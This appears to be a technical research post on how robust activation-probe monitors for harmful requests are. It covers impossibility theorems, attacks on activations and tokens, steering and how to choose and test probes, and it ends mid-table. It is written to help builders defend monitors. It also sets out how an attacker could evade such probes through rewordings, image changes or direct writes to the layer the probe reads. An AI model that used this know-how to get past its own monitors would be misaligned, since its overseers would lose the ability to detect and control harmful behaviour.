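1. Suppose E is a half-space, namely all points whose first entry is below −3.09. It holds Φ(−3.09), or 0.1%, of the distribution.
2. The points within r of E are those whose first entry is below −3.09 + r. They make up half of the distribution at r = 3.09 and 99.9% of it at r = 6.18.
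3. Among all sets with the same share, a half-space gains the least when it expands. This is the hard part of the theorem. If the errors sit in scattered pockets or behind a curved boundary, at least as many points lie within r of them.

If a classifier errs on 0.1% of points drawn from a standard Gaussian, at least 99.9% of points lie within a distance of about 6.2 from an error. This distance does not depend on the dimension d, but the typical length of a point is √d. At d = 4,096 that length is 64, so 6.2 is under 10% of it.

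| Share of errors | At least half of points lie within | At least 99.9% of points lie within | The 99.9% distance as a share of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 6.2 | 10% |
| One in a million | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12% |
| One in a billion | 6.0 | 9.1 | 14% |

Lowering the error rate adds little robustness. Cutting it from 0.1% to one in a billion less than doubles the median distance from a point to the nearest error.

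For a monitor, the argument should be applied to the harmful class alone, because an attacker gains nothing from false alarms. In the earlier example with class means at ±2 and unit noise, the probe misses 2.3% of harmful activations, and half of all harmful activations lie within 2 of a miss. By the inequality, any classifier with that miss rate has at least half of the harmful class within 2 of a miss, so a non-linear probe can't improve on the flat boundary here. The builder can increase the distance only by missing fewer harmful inputs, which in this example means flagging more harmless ones.

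### What each theorem assumes

Real data don't follow a standard Gaussian, and the theorems differ mainly in what they put in its place.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that lie on concentric spheres in d dimensions. According to Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin's *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, steps of about 1/√d are enough on average to fool any model that misclassifies a small fixed fraction of a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the distance as roughly Φ⁻¹(p)/√d for a classifier with accuracy p, which is about 5% of the radius when p = 99.9% and d = 4,096. The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors on this task, such as a rule that classifies each point by its distance from the centre.

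Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi (2018) assumed that a smooth function produces the data from Gaussian noise, much as an image generator turns random numbers into pictures. If a step of length r in the noise changes the output by at most Lr, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality carries over to the data with every distance multiplied by L. The argument applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. If the classifier assigns at most half of the inputs to some class, all but at most 0.1% of inputs lie within 3.1L of an input it puts outside that class.

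The theorem of Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) does not assume a particular distribution. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) restates it using a function h(α, ε), the smallest share of the data that a set holding at least a share α can hold after it is expanded by ε in all directions. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is α, at least a share h(α, ε) of inputs lie within ε of an error. This follows almost directly from the definition, so the strength of the bound depends on how fast h grows for the data in question. For a standard Gaussian, h is the right-hand side of the isoperimetric inequality.

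Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, allowed almost any distribution, provided its density has an upper limit. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the surface, and let V be the class's highest density relative to an even spread. The classifier gets a random point of the class wrong, or a step of at most ε along the surface changes its label, with a probability of at least

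1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With n = 4,096, ε = 0.1 and an evenly spread class (V = 1), this fails for fewer than one point in a billion. They prove a similar bound for a cube whose entries run from 0 to 1, the usual format for images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the published formula for l2 attacks on the cube has an exponent twice as large as it should be. With the correct exponent, a step of length 1 still succeeds against 99.3% of an evenly spread class in a 4,096-dimensional cube, where two random points are about 26 apart.

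The theorems also define a successful attack differently. Gilmer's and Mahloujifar's results require the altered point to be an error by its own true label. For activations, such an error would be a point where the model is processing a harmful request and the probe misses it. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers even a perfect classifier, because it counts any step into another class's region. Such a step may turn a harmful activation into one that a harmless prompt would produce. The attacker would then evade the probe but probably not get the harmful answer.

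### How much room the density limit leaves

Because of the factor V, the sphere theorem's guarantee is much easier to avoid than it appears. At n = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee vanishes once V exceeds about 1.2 billion. A class reaches that density if it spreads evenly over a cap that stops about 5 degrees short of the equator. This cap holds less than a billionth of the sphere's surface, although it looks like almost half, because nearly all the surface lies close to the equator.

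Shafahi and colleagues show that dimension alone doesn't determine how robust a classifier can be. They enlarge each 28 × 28 image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. The dimension grows by a factor of b², and they prove that the length of change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of b. The length of the image also grows by b, so the change needed stays the same relative to the image. In their experiments, classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to attack than classifiers for digits enlarged to 56 × 56, with or without adversarial training, even though the two kinds of image have similar dimensions (3,072 and 3,136). The researchers attribute this at least partly to the photographs being more varied, which spreads each class over more of the space.

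They list other ways around the theorems, such as letting the classifier answer "don't know" so that it labels only a small part of the space. An attacker can still push images into the "don't know" region, which is a problem for an image classifier. This is much less of a problem for a monitor that flags "don't know" inputs, because an attacker gains nothing by moving a harmful input there.

### Measured concentration is too weak to explain the failures

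Mahloujifar and colleagues tested whether real images are as concentrated as the theorems require. They searched for a set that contained at least a chosen share of the images and gained as few as possible when expanded. For l∞ attacks, they grouped the densest images into clusters, covered the clusters with boxes, and took everything outside the boxes as the set of errors. For l2 attacks, they used unions of balls as the set of errors. They then measured the share of held-out images that fell in the chosen set and in its expansion.

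| Data and largest change allowed | Errors in the set found | After expansion | Errors of a robustly trained classifier | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l∞ 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, l2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration therefore accounts for at most about 29 percentage points of the attacker's success rate, leaving the other 24 unexplained. The exception is the digit classifier under l∞ attack, which was already close to the estimated limit. The method shows that a suitable set of errors exists, but not that any training procedure would produce a classifier with those errors.

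Later classifiers support the view that the 2019 gap left room for improvement. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a CIFAR-10 network that is 71.07% accurate under attacks of the same size, an error rate of about 29%. Bastounis and colleagues still consider the inevitability theorems a plausible high-level explanation of observed vulnerabilities, but they acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practical computation.

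### When the data permit a robust classifier

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, derive a condition that the data must meet if a robust classifier exists. They assume that all data lie inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. If some classifier errs on at most a fraction δ of inputs under l2 attacks of length ε, then at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability mass in a set whose volume is at most C × e^(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

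Pal and colleagues call such data concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, a property that works against robustness. The condition follows from requiring a safety margin. A point is safe only if everything within ε of it gets the same label, so the safe points are what remains of the class's region after removing a layer of thickness ε from its edge. In high dimensions that layer holds nearly all the volume. For n = 4,096, a ball of radius 0.9 has about 10^−187 of the volume of a ball of radius 1. Data can therefore meet the tiny-volume condition by keeping a modest distance from the boundary.

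Localization is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has at least 1 − δ of its mass in its own set, and at most a share γ of each class falls within 2ε of another class's set. Then a classifier exists that errs on at most δ + γ of inputs under attacks of length ε. It expands each class's set by ε, removes the overlaps between the expanded sets, and assigns the remaining points in each to its class.

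They construct an example on the same sphere that Shafahi and colleagues used. One class lies within 0.1 radians of a point P, and its density rises without limit towards P. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, so in 4,096 dimensions nearly all of it lies about 90 degrees from P. A flat boundary at 45 degrees from P is at least 0.68 radians from nearly every point in both classes, so a step of 0.6 radians changes almost no labels. The earlier theorem still holds, but it guarantees nothing here because V is infinite.

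### Two studies of dimension from 2026

Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks are fragile because the region a network assigns to a concept has far too many dimensions. They call this region the perceptual manifold and define it as all inputs that the network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it until the network's confidence in the class passes 90%.

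Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio, (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. It equals 10 if the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others. They also computed a lower bound on the intrinsic dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 0% accuracy under attack, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional regions, but even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. In the few classes where the ratio came closest to that of real photographs, some samples were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. Most other samples looked like noise.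 For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was as high for a caption of random letters as for a meaningful one.

Part of this correlation comes from the sampling method. A fragile network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network requires larger changes, which give its samples more in common. The participation ratio therefore partly measures how far each sample moved from its starting noise, which is itself a measure of robustness. Despite this correlation, a high-dimensional region can be robust. For example, a linear probe flags everything on one side of a flat boundary, and that region has all d dimensions whether the nearest harmless activation is at distance 2 or 200.

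Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the input dimension while keeping the image content the same. They took photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images, and shrank the images in each set to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, which gave dimensions from 12,288 to 480,000. For each set and size, they trained networks with every combination of four architectures and four training regimes, three of which were defenses, for a total of 192 networks. They then searched for the smallest image change that fooled each network.

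The reported changes became smaller as resolution rose, but they are measured per pixel value. The figures below are for the most robust network on the food photographs, a ResNet50 with adversarial training. The last column converts the per-value figure into a total length by multiplying it by the number of values and taking the square root of the product.

| Image size | Values per image | Mean squared change that fools 90% of images | Total l2 length of that change |
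|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.000316 | 2.0 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 0.000149 | 2.7 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 0.0000865 | 4.1 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 0.0000568 | 5.2 |

At high resolution, the attacker needs a step 2.6 times longer, but the image's own length grows about sixfold, so the step is shorter relative to the image. If higher resolution only duplicated pixels, the step would grow sixfold too. High-resolution images are therefore more fragile in relative terms, though the total distance to the boundary did not shrink for this network. It did shrink for some other networks, such as an undefended ResNet50 on the AI-generated images, where it fell from about 0.29 to 0.16.

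The study also measured how localized each class is by finding the smallest box that contains its images and has sides along their principal directions. For the seed photographs, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths fell from about 0.45 of the pixel range at 32 × 32 to 0.05 at 96 × 96. For classes this localized, Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative. The researchers leave open whether geometry or the design of the networks causes the growing fragility. A weakness of the box measurement is that they generated at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals in most classes, and these altered copies may vary less than new photographs would.

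One of the four architectures resembles an activation classifier because it is a small neural network that reads the output of a frozen CLIP encoder. Without defenses, it was the easiest of the four to fool at 64 × 64 on both the food photographs and the AI-generated images. The attacker in these tests could change every pixel, as someone who supplies pictures to a multimodal language model can.

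### Robustness takes more training data

Even where a robust classifier exists, the builder may have too little data to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two Gaussian classes in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their model, a single labelled example can be enough for high accuracy on unperturbed inputs, but for any learning algorithm, the number needed to withstand l∞ attacks grows roughly with the square root of the input dimension.

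A classifier can need more labelled examples to withstand an attack than to be accurate without one. Suppose an activation vector has 4,096 entries, each with a mean of +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite sign in the other, and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 4. The builder reverses the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all the labelled examples, and uses the result as the weight vector. With one example, the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time without an attack, but only 0.6% of the time if an attacker can shift every entry by 0.5. Its accuracy under that attack rises to about 77% with four examples and 99.7% with eight.

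For l2 attacks, the distance from each class mean to the boundary is 64/√(1 + 16/m):

| Labelled examples | Distance from class mean to boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 |
| 16 | 45 |
| 100 | 59 |
| Unlimited | 64 |

More training data almost quadrupled the margin, even though ordinary accuracy was near perfect from the start. A builder who stops collecting examples once test accuracy levels off may therefore give up a lot of robustness. To avoid this, the builder can plot the margin on held-out activations against the number of training examples and keep collecting while the margin rises.

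Computation can also be an obstacle. Zhao describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. Statistical-query algorithms are a broad class that learn only from averages over the data. This difficulty doesn't arise in the Gaussian example above, where simple averaging works.

### Do activations meet the assumptions?

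The density-based theorems assume that data fill the space without extreme peaks. But activations come from texts, and there are only finitely many texts of a given length. Covering a 3,584-dimensional ball so that every location is within a tenth of the ball's radius of some point takes at least 10^3,584 points. Even if every possible string of 690 Qwen2.5 tokens produced its own activation, there would be too few activations to cover the ball this way. Most of those strings are gibberish, and people write only a tiny fraction of them.

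Shafahi and colleagues' bound does not formally apply to a finite set of points, which has no volume and infinite density. For data of this kind, they suggest adding a little noise to every point and applying the theorem to the resulting set. This does not help much for short prompts, because balls with a tenth of the radius of the whole space, centered on the activations of all 20-token strings, would still fill less than 10^−3,400 of it.

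**Variation in all d directions.** Some studies find that language models' activations have an intrinsic dimension far below their width. Suppose activations follow a Gaussian that varies equally in k directions and not at all in the rest. The distance of 6.2 stays the same, but the typical length of an activation, measured from the mean, falls to √k.

| Directions k in which activations vary | 6.2 as a share of typical length |
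|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 20 | 138% |

At k = 20, the theorem guarantees only that errors lie within a distance greater than the activation's length, so it does not rule out a robust classifier. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and the distance then becomes 6.2 times the largest standard deviation in any direction. A builder can calculate this distance from the covariance matrix of stored activations.

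When the data vary along only k directions, the proof that attacks must exist no longer applies, but a particular probe may still be vulnerable. An attacker who can write vectors into the model may move activations outside those directions, where ordinary training data contain no examples to constrain the probe's weights.

In high dimensions, the distance from each harmful activation to the nearest harmless one is a misleading test of Pal and colleagues' separation condition, because there are too few samples to fill the space between the classes. In the example with means at ±2 and unit noise, sampled activations from opposite classes are about 90 apart. If that were the true gap between the classes, a classifier could withstand steps of about 45. But half of the harmful class lies within 2 of the probe's boundary, and by the isoperimetric inequality, no classifier with the same miss rate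 can do much better.

Mahloujifar and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it fixes a simple region first and then measures its expansion on held-out data. For a linear probe, the region is the set of activations that score below the threshold, and expanding it by ε means raising the threshold by ε·‖w‖. The held-out harmful activations that score below the raised threshold are the ones that an attacker with full control of the vector could get past the probe with a step of ε. If their share is small enough, the builder has found a classifier that is robust to such steps and doesn't need to consider the impossibility theorems.

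If the share is too large, the Gaussian inequality gives a rough ceiling on how robust another classifier could be. For a probe that misses a fraction α of harmful activations, the median distance to a miss can be at most |Φ⁻¹(α)| times the largest standard deviation within the harmful class. In the earlier two-direction example, the most accurate probe misses about 0.2% of the harmful class and has a margin of only 0.4. The largest standard deviation is 1, so the ceiling is 2.8, and most of that probe's weakness comes from its weights, not the data. A probe that reads only direction A reaches the ceiling if its builder lowers the threshold until it misses the same 0.2%, but it then flags about 12% of harmless activations.

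## Establish which activations an attacker can produce

The margin calculations and impossibility theorems assume that the attacker can add any vector of limited length to an activation. Only someone who writes directly into the residual stream can do that. An attacker who supplies an image can adjust it finely, but the changes pass through the model's layers before they reach the probe. Rewording a prompt can move an activation a long way, though the attacker can't freely choose the direction.

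A guarantee against short steps in activation space therefore doesn't cover every rewording of a prompt. In the worked example with 4,096 dimensions, activations from harmful prompts are typically about 90 apart but only 2 from the decision boundary, so a probe that still detects them after any step of length 1 could miss a reworded harmful prompt.

### How much output one vector controls

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured what an attacker gains by setting a model's input vectors directly. The figures here come from the 2025 ICLR version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*. The eight models tested have 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the results show how an attacker's control might scale but not how exposed a current model is.

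Fort treated the language model as a classifier whose classes are all the possible continuations of a text. He chose a random sequence of target tokens, then searched for a change to the embeddings of the first few input tokens that would make the model produce that sequence. Short targets almost always worked and very long ones failed. In between, the results followed a simple law:

t_max = κ · f · a / n

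- t_max is the target length at which the model gets half of the target tokens right.
- a is the number of input tokens whose vectors the attacker controls.
- f is the share of each vector's entries that the attacker may change.
- n is the number of prompts on which the same change has to work, each with its own target.
- κ, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one fully controlled vector determines. It differs between models.

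In Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, changing one activation vector let an attacker control about 124 output tokens, and changing eight let them control about 910. When the same change to one vector had to work on eight prompts, the attacker controlled about 17 tokens on each, or 134 in total. Each vector seems to give the attacker a roughly fixed amount of control, which they can concentrate on one output or spread over several.

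Fort explains κ by counting bits. A vector of d numbers, each stored in p bits, gives the attacker dp bits to set. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂ V bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of input for each bit of output, then κ × χ × log₂ V = dp, and so

κ = dp / (χ · log₂ V)

With p, V and χ (which Fort calls the attack resistance) fixed, κ grows in proportion to d. For d = 512, 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000, one vector holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, and specifying one output token takes about 15.6 bits. If every input bit fixed one output bit, the vector would determine 525 tokens. With χ = 20, it determines about 26. Fort measured 24 for Pythia-70M, which has this width.

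| Model | Width d | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |

Fort's abstract gives a range of about 16 to 25 input bits per output bit and describes it as stable across model families, but the table supports that range only for the Pythia models. Phi-1 has the same width as Pythia-1.4B but a third of its multiplier. Pythia-2.8B is wider than Pythia-1.4B and should in theory be easier to control, but in practice it isn't. Width matters, but something about training seems to matter too.

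The law also doesn't account for the length of the change to the activations, which Fort didn't limit. In one of his examples, a single entry moves by more than 8. His results therefore concern how many numbers an attacker can set, not how far the attacker has to move them, which is what a probe's margin measures. Fort's attacker also picks the exact output in advance, which someone seeking instructions they don't already have can't do.

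The attacker's control weakened slowly as more unrelated text separated the altered vector from the output. In Pythia-70M, the multiplier stayed at about 24 with up to 100 tokens in between and was still about 8 with 2,000. An altered vector early in a long context could therefore still influence the reply.

Later work on text compression found that input vectors can control even more output tokens. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that one trained input vector can make a model reproduce up to 1,568 tokens, and that capacity grows almost linearly with the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts. For Llama-3.2-1B, 16 vectors were enough to reproduce 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector. These figures aren't directly comparable with Fort's, because capacity depends on how predictable the text is and his targets were random.

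*Progressive Cramming* (2026) argues that the vector steers the model through its attention mechanism, in a brittle way, rather than holding dense information that the model can use flexibly. If so, making a model recite a given text is poor evidence that an attacker could use the same kind of vector to get a competent answer to a new question.

### Text gives less control per token, but not per bit

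Fort ran the same test on Pythia-70M with an attacker who could only replace tokens. Forcing one chosen output token took about 12 input tokens, forcing two took 17, and forcing four took 33. He summarises this as roughly 8 attacker tokens per output token. An attacker who sets activations directly needs to control only 1/24 of one token's vector per output token, which makes that attack about 200 times as strong per input token.

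Most of that gap comes from how much each attacker can choose. A token is one of about 50,000 options, or roughly 16 bits, while an activation vector has 8,192 bits. Text is more efficient per bit, since it takes 8.3 input bits to fix one output bit, compared with 21.7 for activations. Fort regards this factor of 2.6 as a close match for such a simple theory, and suggests that text does better because models are trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

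The match depends on how many bits of each number in an activation the model uses, which Fort notes is probably fewer than all 16. If models used about 6, the two resistances would be equal. His text search also fixed one token at a time, so a better search might need fewer than 8 tokens.

A text attacker can partly make up for the low capacity of each token by writing a longer prompt. For a model like Pythia-70M, a 10,000-token prompt would contain about 156,000 bits of choice, the same number as in about 19 freely chosen activation vectors.

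### Why a yes-or-no classifier is the worst case

Fort uses these results to support the dimension-mismatch hypothesis, which holds that classifiers are vulnerable because attackers control far more input dimensions than the classifier has output dimensions. A classifier divides the input space into one region per class. With ten classes and thousands of input dimensions, all ten regions can meet near a typical point, so a small change to the input can move it into any of them. If the output has more dimensions than the attacker controls, the attacker can make too few independent adjustments to reach most of the classes.

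An image classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs and ten classes, so it is vulnerable. A language model that writes hundreds of tokens can be resistant, which is why Fort's attacks fail beyond a certain target length.

A probe that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" produces one bit. At χ = 20, an attacker would need about 20 bits of control to set that bit. One activation vector in Qwen2.5-7B holds 3,584 × 16 = 57,344 bits, nearly 2,900 times as many. If the probe classified each of 1,000 tokens in a reply separately, setting all the outputs would take about 20,000 bits of control, or about a third of one vector. A single word of text offers about 17 bits of choice, which would be enough to set two bits of output at Fort's rate for text.

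Fort never attacked a probe, so this calculation extends the law well beyond what he tested. It shows only that the attacker has enough control, not that the change is short or leaves the request intact. Shafahi and colleagues showed with enlarged digits that extra dimensions alone don't make a classifier more fragile relative to the size of its inputs.

The hypothesis is more useful as a warning against partial restrictions. Suppose an attacker could change only 1% of the entries in one Qwen2.5-7B vector. The attacker would still control 36 numbers, or 576 bits, far more than one verdict requires. By Fawzi and colleagues' formula for random directions, the attacker would need a step about 10 times as long, but the attack would still be possible.

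### Which vectors text can reach

Text can't produce most of the activations that someone with direct access to the model can set. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this for steering, in which a developer or attacker adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. There are finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points, and adding a vector to one almost never produces exactly another.

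The proof is difficult mainly because real steering vectors aren't random. People usually compute them from the model's own activations, by subtracting the average for one set of prompts from the average for another. Mishra and colleagues show that a match still has probability zero over the random draw of the model's starting weights. Even if someone deliberately picks a vector that makes the activations for two prompts coincide at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

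Tests on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters agreed with the theorem. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers took the nearest available token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back. They also tried prompts with up to 64 worked examples. Some of these prompts produced behaviour like the steered model's, but the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples increased. Text and steering can therefore lead to similar behaviour through different activations.

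For a probe, however, the theorem provides little protection. It rules out exact matches, but text might still come close. It also doesn't cover rounding of the model's numbers, although the researchers got similar results with a model rounded to 4 bits. More importantly, an attacker doesn't need to match a particular vector to evade a linear probe. Any activation that scores below the threshold evades the probe, and such activations fill half the space or more.

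For text, the important quantity is how much the score varies between wordings of the same request. If it varied as much as it does across the whole harmful class in the worked example, about 1 in 44 wordings would score below the threshold without anyone trying to evade the probe. With half that standard deviation, about 1 in 32,000 would. A builder can measure this spread directly. However, real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and an attacker can search for unusual wordings rather than sample at random.

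### How models respond to displaced activations

An attacker who displaces an activation also has to keep the model working. Models tolerate small displacements well. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 equal steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the output had moved.

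For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped and settled near the second prompt's output. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. For very similar prompts, the output changed steadily, which the researchers take as a sign that both activations lie in the same stable region. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and in models with more training, and nearly absent in untrained ones. The main tests covered models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

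Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter and jumps became sharper as more layers separated the change from the measurement. The plateaus disappeared when they held the output of the feed-forward steps constant, but doing the same to the attention steps made little difference.

Whether a plateau helps the defender therefore depends on where the change enters. If it enters at the model's input and the probe reads a late layer, the layers in between may shrink the change before it reaches the probe. If an attacker writes directly into the layer that the probe reads, the probe receives the full change. The later layers may then shrink it enough that the model produces almost the same reply, which would be ideal for the attacker.

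This concern seems realistic. In the worked example, a step of 4 turns a typical activation by less than 4 degrees. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, rotating an activation in a random direction changed the layer output fastest at about 90 degrees from the natural activation.

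A probe's direction isn't random, though, and models react more strongly to some directions than others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer of six models and recorded the angle at which the output left its plateau. They computed directions for concepts such as gender, wealth or language by subtracting the average activations of matched prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, rotating towards gender or wealth changed the output more than rotating in a random direction.

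They then tested mixtures of two directions and summarised the result with an exponent p. If p = 2, only the total size of the change matters. If p is larger, a mixture has to be longer than a change along one direction to have the same effect. Random directions gave about 2 and concept directions about 2.3. At 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5% longer than a change along either one to leave the plateau. If the same rule held for 64 directions, which the researchers didn't test, the mixture would have to be 31% longer. So models seem to suppress combinations of many small changes, but too weakly to rely on as a defence.

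Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) found that moving an activation towards another real activation affected GPT-2 more than moving it in a random direction, which suggested that models are especially sensitive to meaningful directions. But according to a later note on the report, the choice of random baseline may explain much of the difference.

A builder can test whether the model itself depends on the direction the probe reads. To do this, the builder moves activations along that direction by the length of the margin, then compares the change in the model's output with the change from an equally long move in a random direction.

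Finlayson and colleagues also found that models process natural activations differently from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance. Natural activations usually grew in length as they passed through a layer, while the artificial vectors often shrank. At the best layer, a threshold on this growth separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. The difference faded over later layers as the model moved the artificial vectors towards more natural regions. Real activations have structure that a Gaussian with the same covariance lacks, which is a reason to treat the Gaussian ceiling on robustness as approximate.

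It is less clear that the same signal would expose an attack, because the artificial vectors were entirely made up, whereas an attacker can start from a real activation and change it by a few percent. Changing the activation at one token can also be enough to change a whole reply. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at the first token of a response to a harmless question across a boundary between two stable regions made the model refuse to answer.

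### A separate bound for each kind of access

If an attacker can only send text, the builder can estimate the risk by collecting many rewordings of harmful requests, keeping those that still get the harmful answer, and recording the share that score below the threshold. This share is a minimum estimate because an attacker who searches deliberately can evade the classifier more often. It is more useful here than the margin calculated earlier, which shows how far the score has to move but not how hard it is to find words that move it.

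An attacker who supplies images or vectors can make small, precise changes, so the builder can describe the attacker's limit as a distance, but should measure it at the model's input. Let x be the numbers the attacker sets and J the matrix of derivatives of the activation h with respect to x. A small change η in x moves the activation by about Jη and the score by about w·Jη, which is at most ‖Jᵀw‖ × ‖η‖. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the score can change by at most about ε times the sum of the absolute entries of Jᵀw. These estimates are accurate only for changes small enough that J stays nearly constant. For an image, the encoder also restricts which vectors the attacker can produce. A retrieval system that accepts ready-made vectors has no such restriction, but one that computes vectors from submitted documents limits the attacker to text.

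An attacker who can write into the layer the probe reads can change the activation in any direction, as the theory assumes, so the smallest change that evades a linear probe is exactly the margin. The only other limit is how far the activation can move before the model stops giving a useful answer. If the attacker can also retrain the model, the margins no longer bound the attack, because the builder measured them on activations that the altered model may no longer produce.

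## Choose the classifier and test it on ordinary variation

People make typing errors, paste long files into their prompts and ask for answers in unusual styles. If such changes make a probe miss harmful requests, an attacker can evade it without searching for an adversarial input. Tests on ordinary variation are therefore an easy first check. In these tests, a probe's performance depends more on where it reads activations and how it combines token scores than on whether it is linear.

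### The layer and the site

Kramár and colleagues train probes on one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lets them store the activations on disk and retrain the probes quickly. Cunningham and colleagues use a more accurate probe that reads every layer. Storing activations from every layer takes far more space, so they recommend computing them during training instead.

Accuracy on clean test data is a poor guide to the best single layer. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. The best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998, but its layer was 31% of the way through the smallest model, 97% of the way through the next and a little under halfway through the two largest. For the 4-billion-parameter model, resampling the data gave a 95% interval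 for the best layer of 3% to 94% of the model's depth. When many layers score almost perfectly, which one scores highest depends on chance differences in the sample. A builder will learn more by comparing layers on prompts that differ from the training data.

A probe could also read the output of a single attention or feed-forward step before the model adds it to the residual stream. The probes described below all read the residual stream, so their results don't show whether a probe that reads from another site would be more robust.

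### Combining the scores of many tokens

The simplest probe reads only the last token of the prompt. Most others compute a score s_j for every token j and then combine the n scores into one. Kramár and colleagues compared several rules for doing so:

- Mean pooling takes the ordinary average, (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n)/n.
- Moving-average pooling computes m_j = 0.5·s_j + 0.5·m_(j−1) at each token, starting from m₀ = 0, and takes the largest m_j.
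- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, Σ e^(a_j)·s_j / Σ e^(a_j), where a second set of learned weights produces a_j from the token's activation.
- Maximum pooling takes the largest s_j.
- Rolling-window pooling takes the attention-weighted average of every run of 10 consecutive tokens, and then the largest of these averages.

For the last three rules, a small neural network with two layers of width 100 first transforms each activation. These probes have several heads, usually ten, each with its own weights, and add up the heads' results. Kramár and colleagues call the version with maximum pooling MultiMax.

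A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose ordinary tokens score −1, a harmful passage is ten consecutive tokens that each score +8, and the probe flags totals above 0. For attention pooling, let a_j be 8 for tokens that score +8 and 0 for the others, so each high-scoring token gets about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. The rolling window here uses equal weights.

| Pooling rule | Harmful passage in 100 tokens | Same passage in 1,000,000 tokens | 1,000,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores +8 |
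|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
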